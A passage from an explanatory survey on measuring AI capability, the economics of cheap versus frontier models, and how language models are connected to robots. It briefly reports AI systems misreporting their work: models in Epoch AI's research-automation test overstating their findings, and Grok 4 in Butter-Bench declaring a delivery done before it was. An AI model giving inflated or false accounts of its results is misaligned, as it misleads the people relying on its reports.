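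In October, Epoch AI reported a very different result in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. With thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their reports overstated their findings. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew about the human method, so their results can't show whether they could have invented it.

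The same system can refute a conjecture that experts had failed to settle for decades, yet achieve only 2% of the gain from a new training method, so no single level of ability describes it. One likely reason is that a counterexample is quick to check, while research on training methods involves choosing which slow and expensive experiments to run and interpreting noisy results. But Epoch AI tested only one method, so its result can't show how models would do across AI research as a whole.

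The human standard was also unusually high in all these cases, and nearly everyone would score zero on all three tasks. In mathematics, the comparison was with everyone who had ever worked on the problem. In Epoch AI's test, it was with a method that researchers had already found to work, not with what a typical researcher would produce in the same time.

Even within one benchmark, the choice of score can change the conclusion. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests how well models operate a computer on long tasks. With credit for partial progress, GPT-5.5 scored about 49.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.9%, though Opus used four times as many tokens. But these models finished only 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and no model finished more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes. Opus was also better than GPT-5.5 at turning partial progress into finished tasks, which can't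 be seen from their nearly equal partial scores. The completion rate is more useful to someone who needs the job done without supervision, though partial progress may matter to someone who can complete a half-finished job.

### Predicting failures that nobody has tested

If people can check every result, they may not need to know how a model works. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives Quanta Magazine the example of AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein shapes. Its statistical associations are obscure, but they seem to work. Bubeck likewise thinks it is more productive to discuss what models can do than how they do it.

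Mitchell wants models to get the right answer for the right reason because users need to know when to trust them. Tests alone can't settle this. If a retailer checks 300 sorted emails and finds no mistakes, it has only weak evidence of how well the model will sort emails when the shop starts selling insurance or its customers start writing in another language. Knowing what the model relies on can help the retailer predict which changes matter.

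In image recognition, for example, Firestone describes networks that label a cat with the texture of elephant skin "elephant", because they rely more on texture than on shape. Someone who knows this can expect networks to have trouble with any object in an unusual pattern, and they have indeed labelled a honeycomb-patterned umbrella as a chain-link fence. Researchers also used this knowledge to find a remedy. They trained networks on images with swapped textures, and the networks began to classify by shape.

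McCoy and colleagues made a similar prediction about language models in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They reasoned that a model trained to predict likely text should do worse when the correct answer is an unlikely sequence of words, even if the task is otherwise the same. They tested this with a simple code that shifts each letter along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. A test using only natural sentences would not have revealed this weakness.

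Raju and Netrapalli's formula could be useful in the same way. Someone could measure a model's accuracy on short and medium-length lists, then use the formula to estimate the length at which the model will start to fail, instead of assuming that near-perfect results will continue.

Theories about how models reason can also predict failures that don't happen. *Mean Articulation Machines* starts from the same fact as McCoy and colleagues, that models favour patterns common in their training text, and concludes that scientific breakthroughs are "currently out of reach" because of limits in the models' architecture. The mathematical results of 2026 contradict this. Favouring common patterns makes an unusual idea less likely on any one attempt, but it doesn't rule out reaching one through a long series of steps or many attempts.

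McCoy and colleagues avoided this mistake by making a narrower claim and testing it. The retailer could do the same with its email sorter. If the model relies on what a typical complaint looks like, it should do worst on emails that begin like one kind of complaint and turn out to be another. Testing it on fifty such emails could reveal more about future failures than testing it on another 300 chosen at random.

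## Does human-level reasoning matter less than cheap routine processing?

By 2026, on the marketplaces that publish figures, most tokens went through cheap models, which supports the view that cheap routine processing matters more. But most of the money went to expensive models, which supports the opposite view. Neither figure helps much with long tasks, where a person's wage for the same work is usually far higher than the cost of inference and the main question is whether a model can do the work at all.

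### Replacing work without reasoning like a person

The journalist Kelsey Piper made a version of the claim in Vox's *AI doesn't have to reason to take your job* (2025). Responding to the excitement over Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*, Piper thought academics who kept calling the models shallow mimics were failing to address AI's most important implications.

An employer who pays for translations cares about the translations, and a translator who loses that work to a model is no better off if the model didn't understand the text. But this doesn't show that a cheap model can do any particular job. If the model gets some steps of a job wrong too often, the employer still needs a person, whether or not anyone calls the missing ability reasoning.

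*Notes on a World with Generative AI* (Askitas, 2025) compares language models to autoregressive models, which economists use to forecast a series of numbers from its own past. These forecasts don't explain why anything happens, but they are good enough in many situations. They fail when something changes that the past data couldn't reveal. Askitas's example is Volkswagen, whose shares fell nearly 30% within days in 2015 after it admitted cheating on emissions tests. Askitas also concludes that language models can't produce truly novel ideas, but the mathematical results of 2026 contradict this.

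In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson questioned whether imitating people is the right goal. He imagined an inventor in ancient Greece whose machines did every job of the time, such as making pots, weaving tunics and repairing carts. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but no vaccines or aircraft. Most of the rise in living standards since then has come from things that nobody could make before. Brynjolfsson also argued that workers lose bargaining power when machines imitate them, but keep some when machines extend what they can do.

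This is a good reason to care less about whether AI resembles a person, but not a reason to prefer cheap models to capable ones. Low prices made it practical for AI to read ten thousand papers, which people couldn't have done for a hundred dollars. People had also failed for almost 80 years to disprove Erdős's conjecture, and doing so took exceptional mathematical ability.

### Which models people use for which tasks

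Demirer and colleagues matched tokens on OpenRouter to the Intelligence Index score of the model that processed them, which they put on a scale from 0 to 1. In the month to early December 2025, the average score of the models people used was 0.51 for programming and 0.47 for science, but only 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. The best model available scored above 0.7. Models that scored 0.6 or less processed about nine-tenths of tokens.

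Prices varied even more. Users paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation (helping web pages rank highly in search results), $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal queries. Mistakes in legal work can be expensive, so a low price doesn't necessarily mean the work is unimportant.

Users also moved to better models over the year. The median token's score rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 in December, so demand for capability was growing, though most of it was still for models well below the frontier. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, and nearly half of the tokens were for programming. The average score would probably be lower in an economy where less of the work was programming and more was routine tasks like sorting letters.

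By August 2026, according to Tunguz (2026), 84% of OpenRouter's tokens went through models that were not state of the art. Six models carried 80% of the volume, at a blended price of $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Claude Fable 5. Their benchmark scores were about 77% of the frontier score, but this doesn't mean they could do 77% of the same tasks. The missing points may all come from the hardest problems, and buyers differ widely in how often they face these.

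According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), small and mid-sized models match frontier models on straightforward classification, information extraction, short questions and text that follows a template. They tend to fall behind on multi-step reasoning, specialist subjects, and prompts that are ambiguous or designed to mislead. Ambiguity is common in fuzzy tasks, so even a business that only sorts email may need a better model for some messages.

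### Where the money goes

Vercel, a company that hosts websites, also runs a gateway that passes requests from its customers' software to AI models. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) gives these figures for July 2026:

| Developer | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30% | 65% |
| Four open-weight developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) | 36% | 9% |
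| Others | 34% | 26% |

Anthropic's tokens cost 4.4 times as much as everyone else's on average. The gap between token volume and spending was just as wide within programming, where DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens and Anthropic accounted for more than 80% of the spending. Vercel valued every request at list price, so these shares don't reflect any discounts.

CodeSOTA's *Which models do AI agents actually use?* found a similar split in an estimate for 30 apps on OpenRouter. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for about a third of their $74.6 million monthly spending, while Xiaomi's much cheaper MiMo-V2-Pro processed the most tokens.

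Even buyers who pay for expensive models often don't choose the best one. According to Ramp figures quoted by Tunguz, Claude Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the Anthropic tokens used by Ramp's customers, and 11% of Anthropic's revenue from them, a month after launch. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic's annualised revenue still rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. On Vercel's gateway, customers spent more on Opus 4.8 than on Fable 5.

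Open-weight models have since gained share. In August they accounted for 56% of the tokens and 14% of the spending on Vercel's gateway (Vaughan-Nichols, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, 2026). By October their share of tokens had passed 70% (heise online, *Vercel-Index*, 2026). Among Ramp's business customers, frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September (Fortune, 2026).

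Some of this is a reaction to large bills. In the spring, technology executives promoted heavy token use as a sign of a good employee, a fad known as "tokenmaxxing". By July, companies were complaining that costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity, according to *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026).

But a shift to open-weight models isn't always a shift to weaker ones. Nearly all the growth in open-weight developers' share of spending in July came from Moonshot and Z.ai, whose new models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, are built for long agentic tasks. Customers paid more than eleven times as much per token for these two models as for DeepSeek's. Vercel describes them as the first open-weight models to do a meaningful share of the work that had gone to closed models.

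### How one company can produce both patterns

A company can send most of its work to a cheap model and still spend most of its money on an expensive one. Suppose a request costs one cent on the cheap model and 40 cents on the expensive one, and a tenth of requests need the expensive model. For every 100 requests, the company pays 90 cents for the easy ones and $4 for the hard ones. The total is $4.90, of which 82% goes to the expensive model. Using the expensive model for all 100 requests would cost $40.

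Once a cheap model costs very little, improving its ability can save more money than cutting its price. Making the cheap model free would save this company another 90 cents. If the model instead became good enough to take over half of the hard requests, the bill would fall from $4.90 to $2.95, saving $1.95.

Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, takes roughly this approach. 凤凰网's *硅谷开始在大模型上“消费降级”了* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a Wall Street Journal report, says Harvey gives routine tasks to GLM 5.2, which can call on Fable 5 for tasks it classifies as too hard. The article also reports a test in which Cursor, a maker of programming tools, had AI build a web browser from scratch. Using GPT-5.5 throughout cost a little over $10,000, while combining Cursor's Composer model with Opus 4.8 cost $1,339. Cursor sells Composer, and the article doesn't compare the quality of the two browsers.

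This approach fails when the cheap model is confidently wrong, as Jev was on the empathy task, so judging difficulty also requires some capability.

### Why buyers who fear mistakes pay more

Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin's *The Economics of Large Language Models* (2025) offers a theory of how buyers end up with different models. Each buyer has many tasks and values accuracy differently in each. More tokens make an answer more accurate, but each extra token helps less than the one before. A buyer who loses a lot from mistakes therefore keeps paying for quality after other buyers have stopped.

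The number of tasks matters too. If a buyer values all its tasks equally, the model reduces its demand for quality to one number:

demand for quality = value of accuracy per task × (number of tasks)^(1 − σ)

σ is between 0 and 1, and a higher σ means that extra tokens keep improving accuracy for longer. With σ at 0.5, a law firm that values accuracy twice as much as a retailer but has a quarter as many tasks has the same overall demand for quality. Both buy the same number of tokens in total, so the law firm uses four times as many on each task.

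Bergemann and colleagues then suppose that one company has the best model and sets its own price, while competitors sell a weaker model at cost. Buyers with the lowest demand for quality use only the weaker model, and those with the highest use only the leader's. The leader sells buyers in between just enough quality to stop them topping it up with the weaker model. An individual buyer can use Zellinger and Thomson's formula to work out when accuracy is worth its price, and this theory adds how a seller would respond to many such buyers.

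In this result no buyer uses both models, and the evidence for that is mixed. Demirer and colleagues found that in mid-2025 most firms that used several models on Microsoft's Azure cloud service still gave more than 90% of their usage to one. But Vercel (2026) reports that in May 2026 most apps with over a million requests used at least 11 models. Large customers, at least, seem to choose a model for each task based on how much accuracy the task needs.

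Vercel also interprets each use's share of spending as a sign of how expensive a wrong answer is. Back-office agents' share of July's spending, for example, was about two and a half times their share of tokens. That fits Vercel's interpretation, but Vercel doesn't measure the cost of mistakes. The higher spending could also reflect harder work or buyers who are less careful about price. Aubakirova and colleagues found that some models priced near zero still attract little use, and suggest that developers don't find them reliable enough.

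### Many easy steps can make a hard task

A job made up entirely of routine steps can still need a very capable model. If every step must be right, and mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance of finishing correctly is the reliability of one step multiplied by itself once for each step:

| Reliability of each step | All 20 steps right | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
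| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

A model that gets 99% of steps right would score very well on a test of single steps, but errors would spoil almost one in five 20-step jobs.

Mistakes may not be independent. If the same 1% of customers have confusing records that cause mistakes at every step, the other 99% of jobs will still succeed. A company can't tell from the accuracy of single steps whether its mistakes are independent, so it has to test the whole job.

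The calculation also assumes that nothing corrects a mistake. If the system catches and repairs nine out of ten errors before they do damage, reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the success rate over 20 steps rises from 82% to 98%. Noticing mistakes can therefore matter as much as avoiding them in long jobs.

Ordinary code can catch some errors, such as a missing date or a refund larger than the original payment. Others occur in routine steps that each look fine, and recovering from them takes reasoning. Suppose an agent handling a refund opens the account of another customer with the same name. It then finds a real order, calculates the right amount for that order, and writes a polite message confirming it. To catch the mistake, the agent has to notice that the customer complained about a kettle but the order was for a lamp. It then has to work out where it went wrong and cancel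 the refund if it has already sent the money.

### Whole jobs: the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is the best-known test of AI on complete paid projects. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, using 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development, video animation and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a person more than about 11 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and the files the freelancer worked from. Human judges then compare its result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

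In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

These scores are strong evidence that capability still matters a great deal for whole jobs. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are among the most capable models on sale, yet Fable 5.2 completed almost twice as many projects. If a buyer ran a cheaper model many times in the hope that one attempt would succeed, someone would have to check every attempt, and checking an animation or a set of building plans takes time and skill.

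However, the index doesn't measure reasoning alone. In 2025, many attempts failed because the agent produced damaged files, left out parts of the work, or made something that looked amateurish. The projects also exclude work that requires talking to the client or working in a team. A model with a low score may still be useful to freelancers. An architect might use a cheap model to rename 500 drawings, even if it can't design a house.

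### Weak links

Routine steps are often part of a larger job, and the rest of the job can limit how much cheap processing is worth. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They argued that if people can't easily substitute one kind of output for another, growth depends on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve, which economists call weak links.

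For a single job, the limit is easy to calculate:

gain in speed = 1 ÷ (remaining share of time + routine share of time ÷ gain in speed on routine work)

Suppose an insurance claim takes an hour, of which 48 minutes are routine and 12 need judgement. If AI does the routine work ten times faster, the claim takes 16.8 minutes, and if it does it a hundred times faster, about 12.5. Even instant processing would leave the 12 minutes of judgement, so the greatest possible gain is fivefold. Once AI does the routine work a hundred times faster, a model that could also take over half of the judgement would help much more than a faster one, bringing the time down to about 6.5 minutes.

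Weak links may also help explain why spending is so concentrated. When routine processing becomes very cheap, it takes up only a small part of the budget, and most of the rest goes to whatever is still scarce. The economist William Baumol described a similar effect in the 1960s, when he observed that live music and teaching had become relatively expensive because manufacturing had become so productive.

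Sometimes the bottleneck is something other than reasoning. For the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey, it was often a laboratory experiment, which a more capable model can't simply skip. A company can also sometimes remove the step that requires judgement. An insurer might pay every claim under $200 without assessing it and accept a few bad ones, because assessing such small claims costs more than it saves. Some products, such as photo captions, consist almost entirely of routine work, so no other step limits them.

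### What AI costs compared with a person

Data published by METR suggest that the cost of frontier models does not limit them to a few valuable jobs. METR measures the length of its tasks, which mostly involve software, by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

At OpenRouter's token prices, successful runs in these data cost roughly 3% as much as paying a person for the same task, measured at the time horizon of each successive frontier model. This ratio didn't rise as horizons grew from minutes to hours. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks that take a person one to two hours cost a median of $1.29.

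If a success counts only when it costs less than 1/32 of the human price, each model's horizon gets somewhat shorter, but horizons still double about every three months.

The philosopher Toby Ord had found some evidence that the hourly cost of frontier models was instead rising exponentially. He took the budget per task beyond which spending more hardly lengthened a model's time horizon, and divided it by that horizon. This overstates the hourly cost, because the budget has to cover the longest tasks that the model sometimes completes. For GPT-5, Ord was roughly dividing the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. He was right that the cost per task has grown, but the tasks have also become longer.

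The 3% figure may still understate AI's relative cost, since models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length. It also covers only inference. For example, a two-hour task might cost $120 to give to a person, while each AI attempt costs $3.60, takes $20 of somebody's time to check, and succeeds half the time. A good result would then take two attempts on average and cost about $47. Free inference would reduce this to $40, while raising the success rate to 90% at the same price per attempt would reduce it to about $26.

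For long tasks like these, a more reliable model saves more than a cheaper one does. The opposite can be true of short tasks that come in millions, such as captioning the archive's photos, which get done only if inference is cheap enough.

### How frontier abilities become cheap

Today's cheap models can often do what only frontier models could do months or a few years earlier, so the choice between capable and cheap models depends partly on when it is made. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price of a GPT-4-class model fell about 1,000-fold in two years. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

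Part of this comes from better chips and algorithms, and part comes from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer collects a large set of questions and has the stronger model write out answers, often with its intermediate steps. The developer then discards the bad answers and trains a smaller model to produce text similar to the rest. The smaller model can learn from examples that already work instead of having to discover a method by trial and error.

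DeepSeek measured the benefit of distillation in its 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1. The researchers trained two versions of an open model with 32 billion weights. The version trained on problems with rewards for correct answers solved 47% of the problems in a mathematics competition, while the distilled version, trained on examples written with the help of the much larger R1, solved 73%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is an economical way to improve small models, but that going beyond the current frontier may still take larger models and more training.

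A distilled model may not match its teacher on everything, though, because it learns most about the kinds of questions its developer chose. Two models with equal benchmark scores can behave differently on other tasks. This may be one reason why open-weight models processed under 30% of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025, although Demirer and colleagues found them 87% cheaper than closed models with the same score. Privacy concerns and unfamiliar brands could also explain their small share.

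Cheap routine processing therefore depends on earlier spending at the frontier. If nobody built better models, existing abilities could keep getting cheaper, but fewer new ones would reach the cheap models. A small group of customers funds that spending. In Ramp's data, the top 1% of spenders account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, and they cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August 2026, according to Fortune. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, reported in September that AI companies had begun to compete on cost after years of competing to have the best model. If customers switch to cheap copies soon after each new model appears, developers will have less time to recover its cost.

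### Where the claim holds

Cheap processing matters more than human-level reasoning when tasks are short and numerous, a typical answer is good enough, and mistakes do little harm. Examples include tagging photographs, grouping survey answers and making old radio programmes easier to browse. Buyers would not pay more to have this work done by a model that could also prove theorems.

Reasoning matters more when one mistake can spoil a long piece of work, when the situation is unlike the examples a model has learned from, or when errors are expensive and hard to spot. Examples include designing a building, investigating a fraud and choosing the next experiment. The reasoning has to be good enough to finish the job, however low the price, but it doesn't have to resemble a person's.

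Many jobs include both routine processing and difficult reasoning. In software maintenance, a cheap model can label thousands of bug reports for a few dollars, while one difficult repair may need a frontier model running for hours. The labels help the company choose which bugs to fix first, but they're of little use if nobody can fix those bugs.

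## How does a language model become part of a robot?

A language model outputs text, so engineers have to connect it to a robot's motors before it can do physical work. In one design, the model makes a plan and calls skills engineers have already built, such as "pick up the cup". In the other, engineers train the model further to turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Many recent robots combine the two.

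### Planning with ready-made skills

An early planner was SayCan, which Google researchers described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022). The robot had a list of several hundred skills. When someone asked for help with a spill, a language model estimated how useful each skill would be as the next step. A separate program, trained on robots' earlier attempts, estimated the chance that the skill would work from where the robot stood. SayCan multiplied the two:

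score = usefulness of the skill × chance that it works here

Suppose "pick up the sponge" has a usefulness of 0.7, but the sponge is in another room, so the chance of success is 0.05 and the score is 0.035. "Go to the sink" has a usefulness of 0.2 and a 0.95 chance of success, for a score of 0.19, so the robot goes to the sink first. Once it arrives, picking up the sponge is likely to succeed and gets the higher score.

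In another early system, Code as Policies, the language model wrote a short program that called functions for finding objects and moving the arm. The program could include arithmetic, so nobody had to build a special skill for placing blocks ten centimetres apart.

Planners are good at interpreting loosely worded requests, but they can use only the skills they have. For example, if nobody has built a reliable skill for opening jars, the robot can't open one, however good the plan is.

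*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested planning separately from skilled movement by using a small wheeled robot with no arms, which had to help deliver butter in an office. A language model chose each action, such as driving, turning, taking a photo or sending a message. Each model tried each task five times, and three people did the same tasks by remote control with the same tools.

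| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Work out which one holds the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms the pickup | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
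| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

Some of the failures were basic. Grok 4 said that the butter had arrived and returned to its charger six seconds later. Claude got lost while turning to get a better view of a bag. Sharrock and colleagues say that even Claude's 60% for route planning was mostly luck, because its failed attempts happened to move the robot around a corner.

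Each model had only five attempts per task, so a single success changes a score by 20 points. All these models are also now old. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a newer planner from Google. SiliconANGLE reports that the planner uses continuous video to judge when a step is finished. This should help with mistakes like Grok's.

The evidence is mixed on whether planners need robot-specific training. Gemini Robotics ER 1.5, an earlier Google model with such training, averaged 27% on Butter-Bench, well below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. But in November 2026 the Chinese company SenseTime released a robot planner with 27 billion weights that can either write control code or call a separate movement model. The planner averaged 34.7 on a simulated test called RoboDojo, ahead of the frontier model GPT-6 Astra, according to DoNews' *商汤发布机器人视觉语言模型SenseNova-RoboRSI-27B正式版*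 (2026).

### From images to movements

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, doesn't need a list of skills. Google's RT-2 (2023) was the first well-known example. Researchers took a model trained on images and text from the web and trained it to output movements as if they were words. They divided each part of a movement, such as how far the hand moves forward, into 256 steps and represented each step with a token.

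RT-2 could use what it had learned from the web. When asked to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur. It succeeded in 62% of unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for Google's previous model. But the largest version had 55 billion weights and could produce only one to three movements a second.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer VLA from the startup Physical Intelligence. The model has about 5 billion weights and works in three stages.

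The first stage converts the model's inputs into lists of numbers. An image encoder converts small patches of the pictures from up to four cameras, along with a few earlier frames. The model also receives the angles of the robot's joints and a prompt. The prompt's text can give the whole task ("clean the kitchen"), the current step ("open the fridge door"), and the desired speed and quality. The prompt can also include generated pictures of how the scene should look when the step is finished, which show details that are hard to put into words, such as how to grip the handle.

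In the second stage, a network based on Google's Gemma 3 model processes all of this together, so the word "handle" can affect how it uses the patches that show a handle. In the third stage, a smaller network called the action expert produces the robot's next 50 movements in one sequence.

Producing those movements as tokens would be slow. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier model from the same company. Its robots need 18 or 19 numbers for each movement, so a one-second sequence of 50 movements needs at least 900. At one token per number, a chip that generates 335 tokens a second would take nearly three seconds to produce that sequence. Compression reduces the number of tokens, but Black and colleagues still found that this method needed too much computation for real-time control.

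They therefore use tokens for the first part of training, which makes it faster, and then add an action expert that produces continuous paths by a method called flow matching. During training, they mix each recorded movement with random noise:

noisy movement = t × recorded movement + (1 − t) × noise

Here t ranges from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). The action expert learns to predict the difference between the noise and the recorded movement. To control the robot, it starts with pure noise and removes part of the predicted difference in each of several steps. Suppose the right angle for a joint is 30 degrees and the noise starts it at 80. The difference is 50 degrees, so five corrections of 10 degrees would bring the joint to 30. The real model predicts the difference again before each correction, and it adjusts all 50 movements at once.

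Starting from noise also helps when there are several good ways to move. If half the people in the training data reached around the left side of a cup and half around the right, a model that learned the average path would hit the cup. With flow matching, the model can take either route, depending on the starting noise.

Developers are still changing the basic design. DoNews' *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026) describes a model with no separate image encoder, because encoders can lose details of edges and depth that a robot needs. When the researchers continued the model's training on robot movements alone, it succeeded in only 10.7% of tests in altered scenes. Mixing in ordinary image and language data raised this to 69.4%.

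### Acting on an old picture

π0.7 sends most of its robots 50 movements a second, so a sequence of 50 covers one second. The robot doesn't follow the whole sequence. After 15 or 25 movements, the model starts on a new sequence with fresh images, while the robot continues with the old one.

An H100 chip takes 38 milliseconds to generate a new sequence of movements in the simplest setup, and up to 127 when the model also processes earlier frames and goal pictures. If it takes 100 milliseconds, the robot makes its first new movement using an image that is 100 milliseconds old. If the model starts a new sequence every half second, the image is 600 milliseconds old by the last movement. A hand moving at half a metre a second travels 5 centimetres in 100 milliseconds and 30 in 600. This delay matters little when the robot is picking up a plate from a table, but it could be dangerous if a child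 reaches across.

The delay can also make a robot jerk. In 100 milliseconds, the robot makes five more movements from the old sequence. If the new sequence takes a different route around the cup, the hand has to change direction suddenly. Ai and colleagues therefore trained π0.7 to continue from the movements the robot makes while it waits. They simulated delays of up to 12 movements, or 240 milliseconds.

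This allowance limits the size of the model. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a VLA with 552 billion weights, about 110 times as many as π0.7. If the model used every weight for each sequence, at two bytes per weight, an H100 would need 330 milliseconds to read them all once at its full memory bandwidth. Such a model would need many chips, or a design that uses only some of its weights at a time.

### Slow planners and fast controllers

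Developers can use a larger model for decisions that change less often. "Open the fridge door" is usually the right instruction for several seconds, but the hand's position needs constant correction. In Helix, a 2025 system from the robot maker Figure, a model with 7 billion weights interprets the scene seven to nine times a second, while a controller with 80 million weights adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second.

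π0.7 gets its goal pictures in a similar way. A separate model with 14 billion weights needs 1.25 seconds on four H100 chips to generate them. It makes new ones when the instruction changes or after four seconds, and the robot keeps moving while it waits.

Google has used this division since *Gemini Robotics* (2025), which introduced one model for reasoning about physical space and another for movement. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how the newer planner, ER 2, observes the room, chooses steps, directs the VLA and tracks its progress. Jobs can last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. Google has since released another VLA, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as more dexterous, reliable and safe.

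Sharrock and colleagues point out that robot companies use planners much smaller than the best available models. They take this as a sign that more reasoning wouldn't yet help much with jobs such as folding clothes or unloading a dishwasher, where the main limit is the movement model's skill. Their results suggest this changes when a robot has to work around people, since no model detected that the user had moved.

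A robot can run its models on board or over a network. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began offering its models from the cloud for customers' own robots. If a round trip to a server takes 100 milliseconds and π0.7 takes another 127 to run, the total is 227 milliseconds, just within the delay it was trained to handle. If the connection drops, the robot has less than a second of movements left.

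Google's On-Device models avoid this problem. *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (Parada, 2025) announced the first in June 2025, and the second followed in July 2026. But a robot's own computer shares a battery with the motors and is usually less powerful than a data-centre chip, so it needs a smaller or slower model.

### Tests in unfamiliar rooms

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three homes that weren't in its training data. A robot controlled by the model had to put dishes in a sink, clothes in a laundry basket and objects in a drawer. The jobs took about two to five minutes, and the researchers ran each test ten times. The robot consistently did well in all three homes, but the researchers gave partial credit, so moving half the dishes counted as about 50%.

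Ai and colleagues gave π0.7 more varied instructions in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms, and it followed a much larger share of them than the company's earlier models did. Across their experiments, success rates were often above 90% for tasks in the training data, and were between 60% and 80% for new tasks or for familiar tasks on a robot that had never done them.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a test in which a robot was asked to do a new task, loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The robot made a few false starts and did only part of the job, but it did much better when a person told it each step. The researchers then used several coached attempts to train a planner to give the instructions instead, so the robot learned the task without anyone demonstrating the movements.

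Even this task may not have been entirely new. The researchers searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, as well as related material in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much data, it is hard to say which tasks are new to a model.

They also compared π0.7 with people. Ten operators, with an average of 375 hours' practice, tried to fold shirts by remote control with a pair of heavy industrial arms. The operators had folded shirts with a smaller robot but never with these arms, and π0.7 had no data on folding with them either. The operators succeeded in 80.6% of attempts and π0.7 in 80%. The result is impressive, but it doesn't show that π0.7 folds as well or as fast as a person, because the operators had no time to practise folding with these arms and couldn't use their own hands.

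Companies usually test their robots on tasks they choose themselves. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists several attempts at fairer tests. In RoboArena, evaluators at different universities choose their own tasks and compare two models on them without knowing which model is which. LIBERO-Plus alters a popular simulated test called LIBERO. Some models that had scored about 95% on the original fell below 30% after modest changes, such as moving the camera. NEO-VLA, the model without an image encoder, scored 89.7% on LIBERO-Plus in 2026, so a newer model can cope with such changes, at least in simulation.

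### Working without help

A robot that succeeds in a two-minute test may still need help many times a day. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that robots running an earlier model, π*0.6, had made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours without interruption. These were demonstrations, so they don't show how long such robots usually work before failing.

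Work for customers is a harder test. In February 2026, a laundry-folding robot from Weave Robotics ran without help 92% of the time at a cleaning business, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). In an eight-hour shift, the other 8% would be about 38 minutes. That could be one long breakdown or dozens of brief corrections, which would make it easier for a remote worker to help several robots. Another robot packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse, or about one every 22 seconds.

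Both robots used Physical Intelligence models. Parada, of Google, says that the company's own humanoids still need to move faster and that their hands aren't yet as dexterous as a person's.

### Can robots become dexterous without touch?

Rodney Brooks, co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks developers are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that the large sums companies are spending on training won't make today's humanoid robots dexterous. Most of that training relies on video or recordings of people moving, but human hands depend heavily on touch. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. In an experiment Brooks describes, a woman took about four times as long to pick up and light a match after researchers numbed her fingertips.

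Brooks argues that speech recognition worked partly because engineers already knew how to record sound and pick out the parts that matter. They have no comparable tradition for touch. Scientific American quotes Brooks's forecast that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. It contrasts his forecast with that of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who called this "a few-years-away problem" in March 2025.

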